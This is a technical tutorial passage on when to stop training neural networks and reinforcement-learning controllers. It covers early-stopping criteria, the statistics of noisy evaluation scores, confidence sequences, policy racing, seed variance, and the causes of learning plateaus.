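GL(t) is the percentage by which E_va(t), the validation error after epoch t, exceeds E_opt(t), the lowest validation error up to then. Training stops when GL(t) exceeds a threshold α. If the lowest error was 10 and the current error is 10.3, GL(t) is 3%, so training would stop with a threshold of 2% but continue with a threshold of 5%.

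**The quotient of generalization loss and progress** gives the network more leeway while it is still learning quickly. Prechelt divides training into strips of k epochs, with k = 5 in his experiment, and measures progress over the latest strip:

P_k(t) = 1000 × ( mean training error in the strip / lowest training error in the strip − 1 )

Training stops at the end of a strip if GL(t) / P_k(t) exceeds α. Suppose the training errors in a strip are 8.4, 8.3, 8.2, 8.1 and 8.0. Their mean, 8.2, is 2.5% above the lowest error, so progress is 1000 × 0.025 = 25. With a generalization loss of 3, the quotient is 0.12, which is below every threshold Prechelt tested, so training would continue. If the training error had fallen only from 8.004 to 8.000 in equal steps, progress would be 0.25 and the quotient would be 12, which is above all of those thresholds.

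The measure of progress is also high when the training error fluctuates or rises. Prechelt designed it this way to avoid stopping during an unstable phase that the network might recover from.

The **successive increases** criterion, UP_s, stops training when the validation error has risen from the end of one strip to the end of the next s times in a row, however small the increases.

None of these criteria is certain to end a run. Prechelt therefore also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

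He tested 14 criteria on 12 problems. For each problem, he divided the data in three different ways and trained 12 network designs three times on each division, which makes 1,296 runs. During each run he recorded where every criterion would have stopped, so that differences between runs could not favour one criterion over another. Five of the 14 show the pattern:

| Criterion | Average training time relative to GL with α = 2 | Average test error relative to GL with α = 2 | Share of runs in which it found the best result |
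|---|---|---|---|
| UP, s = 2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, α = 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| GL, α = 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| UP, s = 8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |
| Quotient, α = 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |

One of the slowest criteria took about four times as long as the fastest and reduced the test error by about 4%. The best result in each run was the lowest validation error that any of the 14 criteria found, so a lower error could have come later. Even the criterion that found the best result most often missed it in one run out of five. Of the 18,144 recorded stops, 270 (about 1.5%) came from the limit of 3,000 epochs rather than from the criterion.

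Prechelt concluded that fast stopping criteria are better unless a gain of a few percent justifies several times the training time. He recommended generalization loss to developers who train several networks and keep the best, because it finds the best result relatively often for the time it takes. For a single network, he preferred successive increases, or the quotient if the network overfits very little.

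These numbers are not a good guide to today's systems. Prechelt's networks had at most 32 units in a layer, and his datasets had at most 7,200 examples. He expected similar behaviour only on tasks of roughly the same kind and size.

### Why a controller's return behaves differently

A validation set is a fixed list of examples, so scoring the same network on it twice gives the same error, though a different set would give a different error. But a controller's score varies between batches of test episodes even if the policy stays the same.

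A lasting rise in validation error usually means that the network has begun to overfit. A fall in a controller's return could come from a harmful update, a few unlucky episodes or an exploratory change that later improves performance. The controller may also not overfit in this way, because a simulator can supply new episodes indefinitely. If the policy learns to exploit the simulator's inaccuracies, its score in that simulator may rise.

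A controller's training data also depend on its current policy, whereas the examples in supervised learning stay the same whatever the network does. If an update makes the policy drop the pole at once, the next batch of experience consists mostly of falling poles, and the learner may take a long time to recover. A single discovery can have the opposite effect by leading the learner into situations it has never practised. In Prechelt's curves, the first minimum and the later ones never differed hugely, but there is no such guarantee for returns. A patience setting that loses little accuracy in supervised learning may therefore stop a controller before it has learned most of what it could.

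Some of Prechelt's formulas don't work for returns. Generalization loss divides by the lowest error so far, which makes sense for squared errors because they cannot be negative and zero means perfect. Returns, such as those in the grasping experiment, have an arbitrary zero point and can be negative. For example, the threshold in Stable-Baselines3's pendulum example is −200.

The quotient also works only if the training error falls as learning progresses, but when a learner bases its value estimates on one another, that error can grow while the policy improves. The successive-increases criterion is easier to adapt because it uses only the direction of each change, but random variation between checks can make the score fall several times in a row.

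Checking a controller can also take a long time. Scoring a small network on a few hundred validation examples is quick, but five test episodes of a good policy in the pole-balancing task take 2,500 steps. With one check every 10,000 training steps, testing adds 25% to the number of simulated steps. Running fewer test episodes would make the checks faster but the scores less reliable.

### A composite rule for a four-legged robot

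Developers often combine several stopping conditions so that each covers a weakness of another. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) describe such a rule in unusual detail in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*. To find out whether part of a network stays the same while the behaviour changes, they trained one policy for a simulated four-legged robot on walking, turning on the spot and hopping, in a repeating cycle. The rule determined when training moved from one behaviour to the next.

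The robot trained in 8,192 parallel copies of the simulation, and the step counts below add up all of them. A phase ends after 1.5 billion steps in any case. Once it has lasted at least 250 million steps, it can also end earlier, if the two most recent windows of 50,000 episodes meet all of these conditions:

- The mean return in the newer window, μ₂, is at least 500.
- The means differ by at most 5%: |μ₂ − μ₁| / (|μ₁| + ε) ≤ 0.05, where μ₁ is the mean in the older window.
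- The means differ by at most one standard deviation: |μ₂ − μ₁| ≤ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns in both windows together.

The experiment ran through the three behaviours 50 times, for a total of 150 phases. Training would have taken 225 billion steps if every phase had lasted until the cap, and 37.5 billion if every phase had ended as early as it could.

The warm-up period keeps training from stopping during a slow start, and the minimum return keeps it from stopping when the policy has settled on something useless. Hopping and walking have different rewards, so a return of 500 doesn't indicate the same performance in both. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues therefore watched the robot's behaviour to check that the minimum was reasonable. If a phase never reached the minimum return, they went back to the previous checkpoint and tried again with a new seed, up to twice.

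The condition on the standard deviation adds very little. σ measures how much single episodes vary, but the rule compares averages of 50,000 episodes, which vary far less. If the episodes are independent, the typical random difference between two such averages is σ × √(2/50,000), or about σ/158. The rule allows a difference of up to σ, about 158 times as large. With a mean return of 1,000, this condition is stricter than the 5% limit only if σ is below 50.

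That leaves the 5% limit to detect whether the policy is still improving, and it can miss large gains. If the mean return grows by 4.9% from each window to the next, it counts as flat under the rule. Ten more windows of such growth would multiply the return by 1.049¹⁰, or about 1.61. If training stopped when the return had just reached the minimum of 500, it would miss a rise to about 807. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each window covers 50 million steps and the ten windows would take 500 million. A phase that ended at 250 million steps could have run all ten and stayed well below its cap of 1.5 billion.

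This is a weakness of the rule, but it doesn't show that the robot's phases ended too soon. For the study, a policy also only had to perform each behaviour recognisably, not as well as possible. Stopping too soon would matter more to someone who copied the rule to train a controller they meant to use.

A developer could shrink the blind spot by lowering the tolerance. A limit of about 0.5% per window would keep growth over ten windows to 5%. The developer could also keep the 5% limit but compare the newest window with the one ten windows earlier, or test the slope of a line through all of them. Either comparison needs more than 500 million steps of data, twice the length of the original warm-up, before it can first stop a phase.

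## Telling a plateau from noise

The plateau rules in the previous section compare scores as if each were exact. If the random variation between batches of test episodes is larger than the improvement the developer is looking for, the developer can miss real progress or mistake noise for progress.

### How precise one score is

If the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent episodes has a standard deviation of only s/√n, known as the standard error. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true mean 95% of the time. With enough episodes, it is roughly

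average ± 1.96 × s/√n

Suppose the returns have a standard deviation of s = 100. This is realistic for the pole-balancing task, where the earlier policy that immediately drops the pole in one episode out of twenty has a standard deviation of about 109. With ten test episodes, the interval is the average plus or minus 62. Narrowing it to plus or minus 10 takes about 384 episodes.

The formula can also fail completely when bad episodes are rare. This pole controller has a 60% chance of balancing for the full 500 steps in all ten test episodes. The developer would then calculate a standard deviation of zero and report a mean of exactly 500, although the true mean is 475.

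Comparing two scores is harder because both vary. With s = 100 and ten episodes per check, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 45. If the policy hasn't changed, the second score will exceed the first by 20 or more a third of the time, and a patience rule with a minimum gain of 20 would count this as an improvement. The measured gain from a real improvement of 20 will be less than 20 half the time.

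Averaging over more episodes helps, but often not enough. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on learning while agents and tasks come and go, gives a common test of stability in which the moving average of the return must differ by less than a small threshold ε from its value W episodes earlier. Suppose each average covers 100 episodes, the two averages share no episodes, and ε is 5. A policy that has stopped improving passes this test 28% of the time, and one that gains 10 points between the two averages passes 22% of the time. A pass is therefore almost no evidence that the policy has stopped improving.

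In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) took a partly trained policy for a simulated humanoid, shifted its parameters by various amounts and estimated the reward at each point. When they used as few episodes as learners typically do, the estimates varied so erratically that they couldn't tell good points from bad ones. The reward changed fairly smoothly across the same region when they estimated it from many episodes. A jagged learning curve may therefore come from too few test episodes rather than from an unstable policy.

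### Testing whether the slope is zero

A developer can use more of the data by fitting a straight line through many recent scores. One open-source library for robot learning has a stopping rule that does this. By default, the rule fits a line to the median return from each training iteration and tests the hypothesis that the true slope is zero. Training stops when the p-value exceeds 0.99. The library's documentation calls the p-value the "probability of convergence" and describes the threshold as 99% certainty.

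A p-value is the probability of getting a fitted slope at least as many standard errors from zero as the observed one if the true slope were zero. Because the calculation assumes that the curve is flat, it is a mistake to read the p-value as the probability that the curve is flat.

If the curve is flat and the noise meets the test's assumptions, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 0.99 in only 1% of checks. This requires the fitted slope to be within about a hundredth of a standard error of zero, which happens only by chance. The rule would take 100 independent checks on average to end a run that has stopped improving.

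A rising curve passes almost as often if the noise is heavy. When n equally spaced scores have independent noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted slope is

SE = σ × √( 12 / (n³ − n) )

With 20 scores and σ = 20, this is 0.78 points per evaluation. Suppose the true score is rising by 0.4 per evaluation, which would add 40 points over the next 100 evaluations. The rule would stop training in 0.88% of independent checks, compared with 1% for a flat curve. If the developer initially thought the two cases equally likely, a stop should raise their estimate of the probability that the curve is flat only from 50% to 53%.

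The rule depends on the noise, although the documentation presents it as independent of the noise and counts this as an advantage, since nobody has to tune a threshold to the size of the returns. The p-value depends on the slope relative to its standard error, so the same slope becomes harder to distinguish from zero as the noise grows. With σ = 60, the rising curve would pass 0.99% of the time.

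Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If training stops whenever the p-value is above 0.05, it stops on a flat curve 95% of the time, but it still stops on the rising curve in the example about 92% of the time. With only 20 noisy scores, the test rarely detects a slope even when there is one.

Zhang, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods*, tried a similar test on networks that classify images. They fitted a line to recent training errors and cut the learning rate unless the data showed with high confidence that the error was still falling. After the first cut, the test triggered further cuts too soon, and the networks ended with worse training error and accuracy than under another test.

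### Showing that the slope is small

In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out that failing to find a difference is not evidence that there is none. They recommend an equivalence test, which presumes the methods differ until the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin below which a difference wouldn't matter, then concludes that two methods are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside that margin.

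The same idea works for a learning curve. The developer sets a margin m for the slope and stops training only if

|fitted slope| + t × SE < m

where t is about 1.66 for a 90% interval with around 100 scores. A 90% interval corresponds to a 5% test, because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against a slope of +m and the other against −m. When the data are too noisy to settle the question, the interval is too wide and training continues.

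Suppose each evaluation averages 25 test episodes whose returns have a standard deviation of 100, so the noise is 20 points per evaluation. The developer sets a margin of 0.1 points per evaluation, a slope that would add 10 points over 100 more evaluations. Even if the fitted slope is exactly zero, the interval fits inside the margin only after about 110 evaluations, or about 124 for a 95% interval.

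The fitted slope is almost never exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing the test when the true slope is zero, the developer needs about 160 evaluations. With one evaluation every 10,000 training steps, this means training for 1.6 million steps while the curve is flat.

Running 100 test episodes per evaluation instead of 25 lowers the noise to 10 and the minimum from 110 evaluations to about 70, but it raises the total number of test episodes from 2,750 to 7,000. Accepting a larger margin of 0.5, with the original noise, lowers the minimum further, to about 38 evaluations. However, a slope of 0.5 would add 50 points over the next 100 evaluations.

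An equivalence test therefore requires the developer to choose a margin, which some researchers prefer to avoid. Zhang and colleagues used an equivalence test in an earlier version of their method to decide when to cut the learning rate. They replaced it with a simpler test that needs no margin and report that it is as robust. However, training continues after a cut in the learning rate, so a mistaken cut may do less harm than a mistaken stop.

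These calculations also assume that the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the next. This assumption often fails, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar policies and may share the same temporary weakness. Moving averages increase the dependence, since neighbouring averages share most of their episodes.

In their review *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, Wu and Kawai (2025, revised June 2026) applied a rule designed for independent data to series in which each value partly carried over from the one before. The rule was supposed to estimate the mean to within a set tolerance 95% of the time. It succeeded 87% of the time when the correlation between neighbouring values was 0.3, 60% at 0.7 and only 25% at 0.95. One remedy is to divide the series into long blocks and estimate the uncertainty from the variation between block averages.

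A plateau is much easier to identify once the run is over. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits a smooth curve to all the scores from a finished run, then marks the earliest point after which the curve stays nearly level for a while and never rises much higher. This is a reasonable way to describe a finished run, but a stopping rule can't use it because the later scores don't exist yet. The paper uses a separate rule to stop training.

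### What repeated looks do

When episodes either succeed or fail, a developer may stop as soon as the policy succeeds in, say, at least 9 of 10 test episodes. Suppose the true success rate is only 70%. The probability of passing one such test is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

The developer might accept a 15% risk for a single test. But if they test a fresh block of ten episodes at every check and the policy doesn't improve, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 blocks is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. Checking the last ten episodes after every new episode gives the policy even more chances to pass, because it is judged on those 20 blocks and on all the groups of ten that overlap them.

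Requiring ten successes out of ten doesn't solve this. The same policy would still pass at least once in 20 blocks 44% of the time. Larger blocks are more effective:

| Pass mark | Policy that succeeds 70% of the time: passes one block | Same policy: passes at least once in 20 blocks | Policy that succeeds 95% of the time: passes one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 15% | 96% | 91% |
| 10 of 10 | 2.8% | 44% | 60% |
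| 45 of 50 | 0.07% | 1.4% | 96% |

A pass mark of 45 out of 50 requires the same 90% success rate as 9 out of 10, but it rejects the weak policy far more reliably and accepts the strong one slightly more often. But each check takes five times as many test episodes.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the developer calculates it once, after a number of episodes fixed in advance. If they recalculate it after every episode and stop when the result looks good, they have many chances to stop on a misleading result. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), which tests programs that play games with hidden information, makes this point about evaluating a program one hand at a time.

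### Stopping a test when the estimate is precise enough

A developer can let the data decide how many test episodes to run. The simplest method is to continue until the interval is narrow enough, meaning that

1.96 × s_n/√n ≤ ε

where s_n is the standard deviation of the first n returns and ε is the largest acceptable error. This saves episodes when returns vary little. But the test is most likely to end early when s_n happens to be too small, which is also when the interval is too narrow.

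How much this matters depends on how skewed the data are. Wu and Kawai tested the rule on simulated values with a moderately skewed distribution. Its estimate was within the tolerance 95.7% of the time, close to the intended 95%, and it took 431 samples on average. On a much more skewed distribution, where rare values are enormous, the rule succeeded only 83% to 85% of the time. Raising the minimum number of samples from 20 to 1,000 barely helped.

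They also tested a rule that stops when the average itself hardly changes from one sample to the next, much as some plateau rules do. On the moderately skewed data, it stopped after only 129 samples on average and was within the tolerance 74% of the time. Each new sample moves an average of n values by only about 1/n of its distance from that average, so the changes shrink as n grows, even if the average is still far from the true mean.

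A two-stage test avoids some of these problems. The developer first runs a pilot batch to estimate the standard deviation, uses that estimate to set the number of episodes, and then collects fresh data. Wu and Kawai tested a cautious version, which inflates the pilot estimate and assumes a known limit on how extreme the values can be. Its result was within the tolerance 99.9% of the time on the moderately skewed data, but it took 2,194 samples. On the highly skewed data, it succeeded only 74% of the time, because the pilot batch gave too poor an estimate of the standard deviation.

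Success rates are easier to handle because each outcome is either 0 or 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number of episodes that works for any true success rate:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of error. For a 95% chance of being within 10 percentage points, n is 185. The developer fixes n beforehand and checks the result only once.

### Intervals that stay valid however often one looks

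A developer who wants to check the results after every episode can use a confidence sequence, which Wu and Kawai's review does not cover. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each episode, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value.

This lets the developer stop at any time, for any reason, because if all the intervals are correct, so is the one at the moment they stop. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the converse, that a guarantee covering every stopping rule must also cover all the intervals at once, since one possible rule is to stop at the first interval that misses the true value.

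*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on checking explanations of how neural networks work, gives a simple construction that also suits success rates. The interval after n episodes is the observed rate plus or minus

b_n = √( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) ), with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

This divides the total chance of error, δ, among all the looks. Later looks get smaller shares, and the shares add up to δ however long the test continues.

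The drawback is a wider interval. With δ = 0.05, it is plus or minus 26 percentage points after 100 episodes, compared with 14 for a single planned look using Hoeffding's inequality. After 1,000 episodes, the figures are 9.5 and 4.3.

Suppose the developer wants to confirm that a policy succeeds at least 80% of the time, and it succeeds in 95% of its test episodes. The lower end of the interval reaches 80% after about 350 episodes, whereas a single planned check would need only 82. With the longer test, the developer can check after every episode, and a policy that really succeeds only 70% of the time still has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. Under the "9 of 10" rule, the same policy would almost certainly pass eventually.

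This guarantee applies only if the policy stays the same during the test. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) states that the candidate policy is fixed and that the learner never trains on the test data. If training continues between checks, the episodes come from different policies, so there is no single success rate to estimate.

A developer can still test a series of checkpoints by running a separate confidence sequence for each and dividing the allowed chance of error among them. With 20 checkpoints, each gets 0.25% instead of 5%. In the example, this raises the number of episodes from about 350 to about 430. The increase is modest because the interval depends on the error probability only through its logarithm.

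All of this measures how good a policy is now, not whether further training would improve it. For some simpler learning problems, that can be tested too. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) gives a rule that stops training when the result is provably close to optimal, at a chosen level of confidence. The paper sets out the rule for convex problems, in which any point that small changes can't improve is also the best overall. A controller's neural network has no such guarantee, because training can get stuck, as with the policy that always pushes left.

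### Racing several policies against each other

Often the developer only needs to know which of several policies is best. A clearly bad policy doesn't need hundreds of test episodes, so it makes sense to use most of the episodes on the policies that are hard to tell apart.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, do this inside the learning process. Their learner repeatedly generates a group of λ policies, keeps the best μ and uses them to generate the next group. To choose the best μ, it holds a race:

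1. It tests every policy once.
2. In each round, it tests every undecided policy once more and recalculates its confidence interval.
3. It selects a policy once enough of the others are clearly worse, meaning that their intervals lie entirely below its own.
4. It discards a policy once enough of the others are clearly better.
5. The race ends when it has selected μ policies or reached a limit on the number of rounds.

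To keep the intervals valid over all the rounds, Heidrich-Meisner and Igel divide the chance of error by the largest number of intervals the race could require. If returns lie within a known range of width R, the half-width after t episodes is

R × √( ln(2B/δ) / (2t) )

where B is that number of intervals. If the race selects μ policies before reaching the limit, they are truly the best μ with probability at least 1 − δ. If it reaches the limit first, the learner fills the remaining places by average return and allows more rounds next time.

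Suppose six pole-balancing policies race for up to 100 rounds, so that B is at most 600, with returns between 0 and 500 and δ = 0.05. The formula separates policies with average returns of 60 and 480 after 29 episodes each. Separating averages of 470 and 480 would take more than 50,000 episodes each, so the race would reach its 100-round limit first. This hardly matters for selecting parents, since either policy would do. But if a developer uses a race to check whether training has produced a 10-point improvement, the race will usually end without separating the old policy from the new one.

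Heidrich-Meisner and Igel also tried an interval that uses the measured standard deviation. It is narrower when returns vary little compared with their possible range, but only after enough episodes. They report that racing made their learner faster and more robust. *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) describes a more recent method, which eliminates candidates using tests that allow the data to be checked repeatedly and stops when one candidate remains. Its error guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only after a long enough initial period.

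Racing is harder on real machines. Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, point out that one can't sensibly pause one policy's test on a robot, try another policy on the same robot and later resume the first test where it stopped. Switching between complete episodes is possible, but somebody may have to reset the robot each time.

Their alternative ends an episode early if, after a grace period, the policy is clearly behind the best one so far. In tests across five settings, this saved up to 75% of the computing time. The method compares scores directly, without confidence intervals, so an unlucky start can eliminate a good policy.

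### Why one run says little about a method

More test episodes give a better estimate of one policy. They don't show what the same training method would produce with another seed.

Fixing the random seed makes a training result repeatable, but the result may still be atypical. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on software for training simulated robots, demonstrates this with a hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided. Five runs with different seeds produced widely spread curves, although the other settings and the test episodes were the same.

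Suppose the true mean returns of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 50, while single episodes of any one policy have a standard deviation of 100. With r runs and m test episodes per run, the standard error for the method's average return is

√( 50²/r + 100²/(r × m) )

One run with 10,000 test episodes gives a standard error of 50, while ten runs with only ten test episodes each give about 19. More testing reduces the error from variation between episodes, but only more runs can reduce the error from variation between runs.

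According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Henderson and colleagues emphasised in 2018 that high variance and uncontrolled randomness make results in the field hard to interpret. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single averages. Researchers calculate these intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets from the runs they have and checking how much the result changes.

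Agarwal and colleagues also proposed the interquartile mean, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes as the average after removing the top and bottom quarter of runs. It keeps one unusual seed from dominating a comparison between methods, but it can exclude failed runs. If six of eight runs reach 480 on the pole-balancing task and two reach 10, the ordinary mean is 362.5 and the interquartile mean is 480. A developer who can do only one run should care about the 25% chance of getting a useless controller.

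*CRAX* (2026) trained controllers with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks. On average, the 95% interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two of the tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three scores happened to be close together and the next 17 were more spread out. Similar scores from three runs are therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

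The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. This may be true for a rough picture of one method, but telling two similar methods apart takes many more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates the number of seeds per method from the variation its authors measured: 16 to establish a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These figures fit the standard formula

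seeds per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

with a standard deviation between seeds, σ, of about 5 points. Δ is the gain, and the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% test. The guide warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between batches of test questions, in place of σ.

Showing that two methods perform equally well also takes many runs. Knopov compared two ways of training an image model using two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that this design had only about a 3% chance of confirming that the methods were equivalent within the chosen margin. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required 12 runs each.

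*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests planning such a comparison with a pilot of around ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation. This estimate is rough, because if scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 1.8 times as large, which would more than triple the number of seeds needed. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend planning with a cautious upper estimate of the standard deviation.

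A developer who needs one good controller can test the policy they intend to use, so they don't have to estimate the average over all seeds. But runs with other seeds can help them interpret a plateau. If one run on the pole-balancing task levels off at 300 and another with the same settings reaches 480, the first has converged prematurely. If every run levels off near 300, that may be the best this learner can do, or the runs may all have got stuck in the same way.

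## Plateaus that are followed by further learning

Careful testing can show that a score has stopped rising, but not that it will stay flat. The learner may have found the best policy it can, or something else may be holding the score down, usually updates that have become too small, a local optimum, skills that interfere with each other or too little exploration. Some of these plateaus end with further training, while others last until the developer changes something.

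### Schedules that shrink the updates

Many learners make large updates early in training and smaller ones later. Delipetrev (2016) describes how this can mislead a stopping rule in *Nested Algorithms for Optimal Reservoir Operation*. He trained a learner to decide how much water to release each week from a reservoir in what is now North Macedonia. It learned from 45 years of weekly records, with one year per episode. Its states combined 52 weeks, 73 storage levels and five classes for each of two inflows, for a total of 94,900.

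Delipetrev first tried to stop training when the best policy no longer changed between episodes. This didn't work because the possible releases depend on the inflow, so the best action kept changing. He then added up the changes in the learner's estimates and stopped when the total fell below a threshold. But he also lowered the learning rate from 1 to almost 0 during training. As he points out, this directly lowers the measured rate of learning, whether or not the estimates are correct.

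A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that an estimate is always wrong by 1 and that the learning rate at step t is 0.5 × 0.99^t. The size of the update is then

0.5 × 0.99^t × 1

The updates fall below 0.001 after 619 steps, although the error is as large as it was at the start. If the error were 100 instead of 1, the updates would fall below that threshold after 1,077 steps, delaying the stop by only 458 steps.

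Late discoveries also have little effect. If the learner first tries a good action at step 700, the learning rate is about 0.00044, so the update corrects only 0.04% of the error. Delipetrev reduced random exploration over the same period, which makes late discoveries rarer.

A developer can avoid this problem by monitoring the error before multiplying it by the learning rate. In a random environment, individual errors never disappear, but their average for each state and action should approach zero. The developer can also restart training from a checkpoint with a higher learning rate. If the score rises again, the learning rate schedule probably caused the plateau.

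Delipetrev's learner produced a useful policy, which did better than one from a more traditional planning method on ten years of records not used in training. However, this doesn't show that the learner had finished learning.

### Dead ends

A learner can also get stuck while its updates are still large. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a higher score the closer it ends up to the exit in a straight line. One corridor ends at a wall 2 metres from the exit. The real route goes as far as 14 metres from the exit before it turns back. Once the robot has learned to drive to the wall, any small change in its behaviour lowers the score.

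Random exploration is unlikely to get the robot out of the dead end. If leaving requires ten unusual choices in a row, and the robot makes each with a probability of 10%, it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. Even then, it earns a higher score only if it also completes most of the remaining route. Waiting longer or running more test episodes would show the same flat score.

An alternative, novelty search, rewards the robot for reaching places it hasn't been before. After enough visits to the dead end, the robot earns little reward for returning there. But a large maze has many new places that lead nowhere, and the robot may spend most of its time exploring them.

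### Learning one skill at a time

A score can look flat because the policy is in a dead end, where small changes make it worse, or because small changes are improving it very slowly. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) derives the second kind of plateau exactly for a very simple task. The learner sees one of two signals, presses one of two buttons, and earns 1 if the button matches the signal and 0 otherwise.

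Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the learner presses the right button for each signal. The score is J₁ + J₂, so its maximum is 2. The learner has separate parameters for the two signals, plus a shared parameter that makes one button more likely whatever the signal. If the updates are very small, the two skills improve at these rates:

rate of J₁ = 2x₁² − x₁x₂

rate of J₂ = 2x₂² − x₁x₂

Here x₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and x₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). The first term in each line comes from practising the skill itself. It is tiny when J is close to zero, because a learner that almost never presses the right button almost never gets a reward to learn from. The second term is interference, which occurs because practising one skill moves the shared parameter in a direction that hurts the other.

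Suppose the learner responds correctly to the first signal 5% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. Improving the stronger skill then makes the weaker one worse, with J₂ rising at a rate of 0.113 and J₁ falling at a rate of 0.007.

Suppose a different learner responds correctly to the second signal 99% of the time but to the first only 1% of the time. Its total score is 1, half the maximum. The score rises at a rate of about 0.0002, roughly 640 times slower than the rate of 0.125 when both skills are at 50%. Most plateau rules would stop training here. But J₁ is still rising slightly, and it rises faster as the learner presses the right button more often. If training continues long enough, the total score approaches 2.

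This kind of plateau occurs only when there is interference and the learner generates its own training data. Schaul and colleagues simulated many runs that started with low scores. In 20% of the runs where the learner trained on its own choices, the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less before the learner reached the optimum. Very flat plateaus disappeared when each signal had its own parameters, the learner chose buttons at random during training, or somebody told it the right answer.

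With eight signals and eight buttons, most learning curves looked like staircases. The first plateau typically came after about three skills, and each later one took exponentially longer to overcome. A patience setting long enough for the early plateaus may therefore be much too short for the next one. If the first three plateaus lasted 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million steps, a run with a patience of 200,000 steps would get past the first two and stop during the third.

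Real controllers are far more complicated than this task. Schaul and colleagues hypothesize that interference might explain plateaus in video games such as *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player must collect pellets and avoid or sometimes eat ghosts. They note, however, that many complex tasks show no such plateaus.

A developer can look for interference by scoring the parts of a task separately. For a drone, these might be speed, passing through gates and recovering from a bad turn. If one part stalls while another improves, and the stalled part starts improving later, interference is a likely cause. Training a separate network for each part on the same fixed data is a stronger test. Looking at the curves of single runs also helps, because an average over many seeds smooths out steps that occur at different times.

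### Running out of exploration

A policy that always picks the same action can't discover a better one. Researchers measure how varied a policy's choices are by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each action, and the sum runs over all actions. With two equally likely actions, the entropy is 0.69. It falls to 0.06 if the policy picks one of them 99% of the time, and to zero if the policy always picks the same one.

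*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how entropy changes as language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems. The model is the policy, and each action is the next token, a small piece of text. The model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct.

They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 updates. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, the figures were 93% and 94%, so the last two-thirds of training produced less than 7% of the improvement.

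Their theory explains why entropy falls. For a simplified learner, the change in entropy after one update is roughly

−η × Cov( log π(a|s), π(a|s) × A(s,a) )

Here η is the step size, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and A(s,a) is the action's advantage, or how much better its outcome is than the policy's average. Entropy falls when training rewards an action that is already likely and rises when it rewards a rare one. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance on one model and found that it stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

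They also found that accuracy R closely followed a simple curve:

R = b − a × e^H

Three different training methods produced the same curve, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the constants a and b depend on the model and the training data rather than the method. The formula gives a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached when the entropy falls to zero. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, for example, the formula gives an accuracy of 37% at an entropy of 0.5 and a maximum of 50%.

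However, their remedy raised scores above those of a run that had levelled off. One version, KL-Cov, penalises large changes to the probabilities of the very small share of tokens whose covariance is far above the average. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. The same model could therefore learn more from the same data than it had learned when the ordinary method levelled off.

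A policy with low entropy can also be confident but wrong. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models that lost more entropy were also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy. A policy's certainty is therefore not a reliable sign that learning is complete.

### Two plateaus from the same model and data

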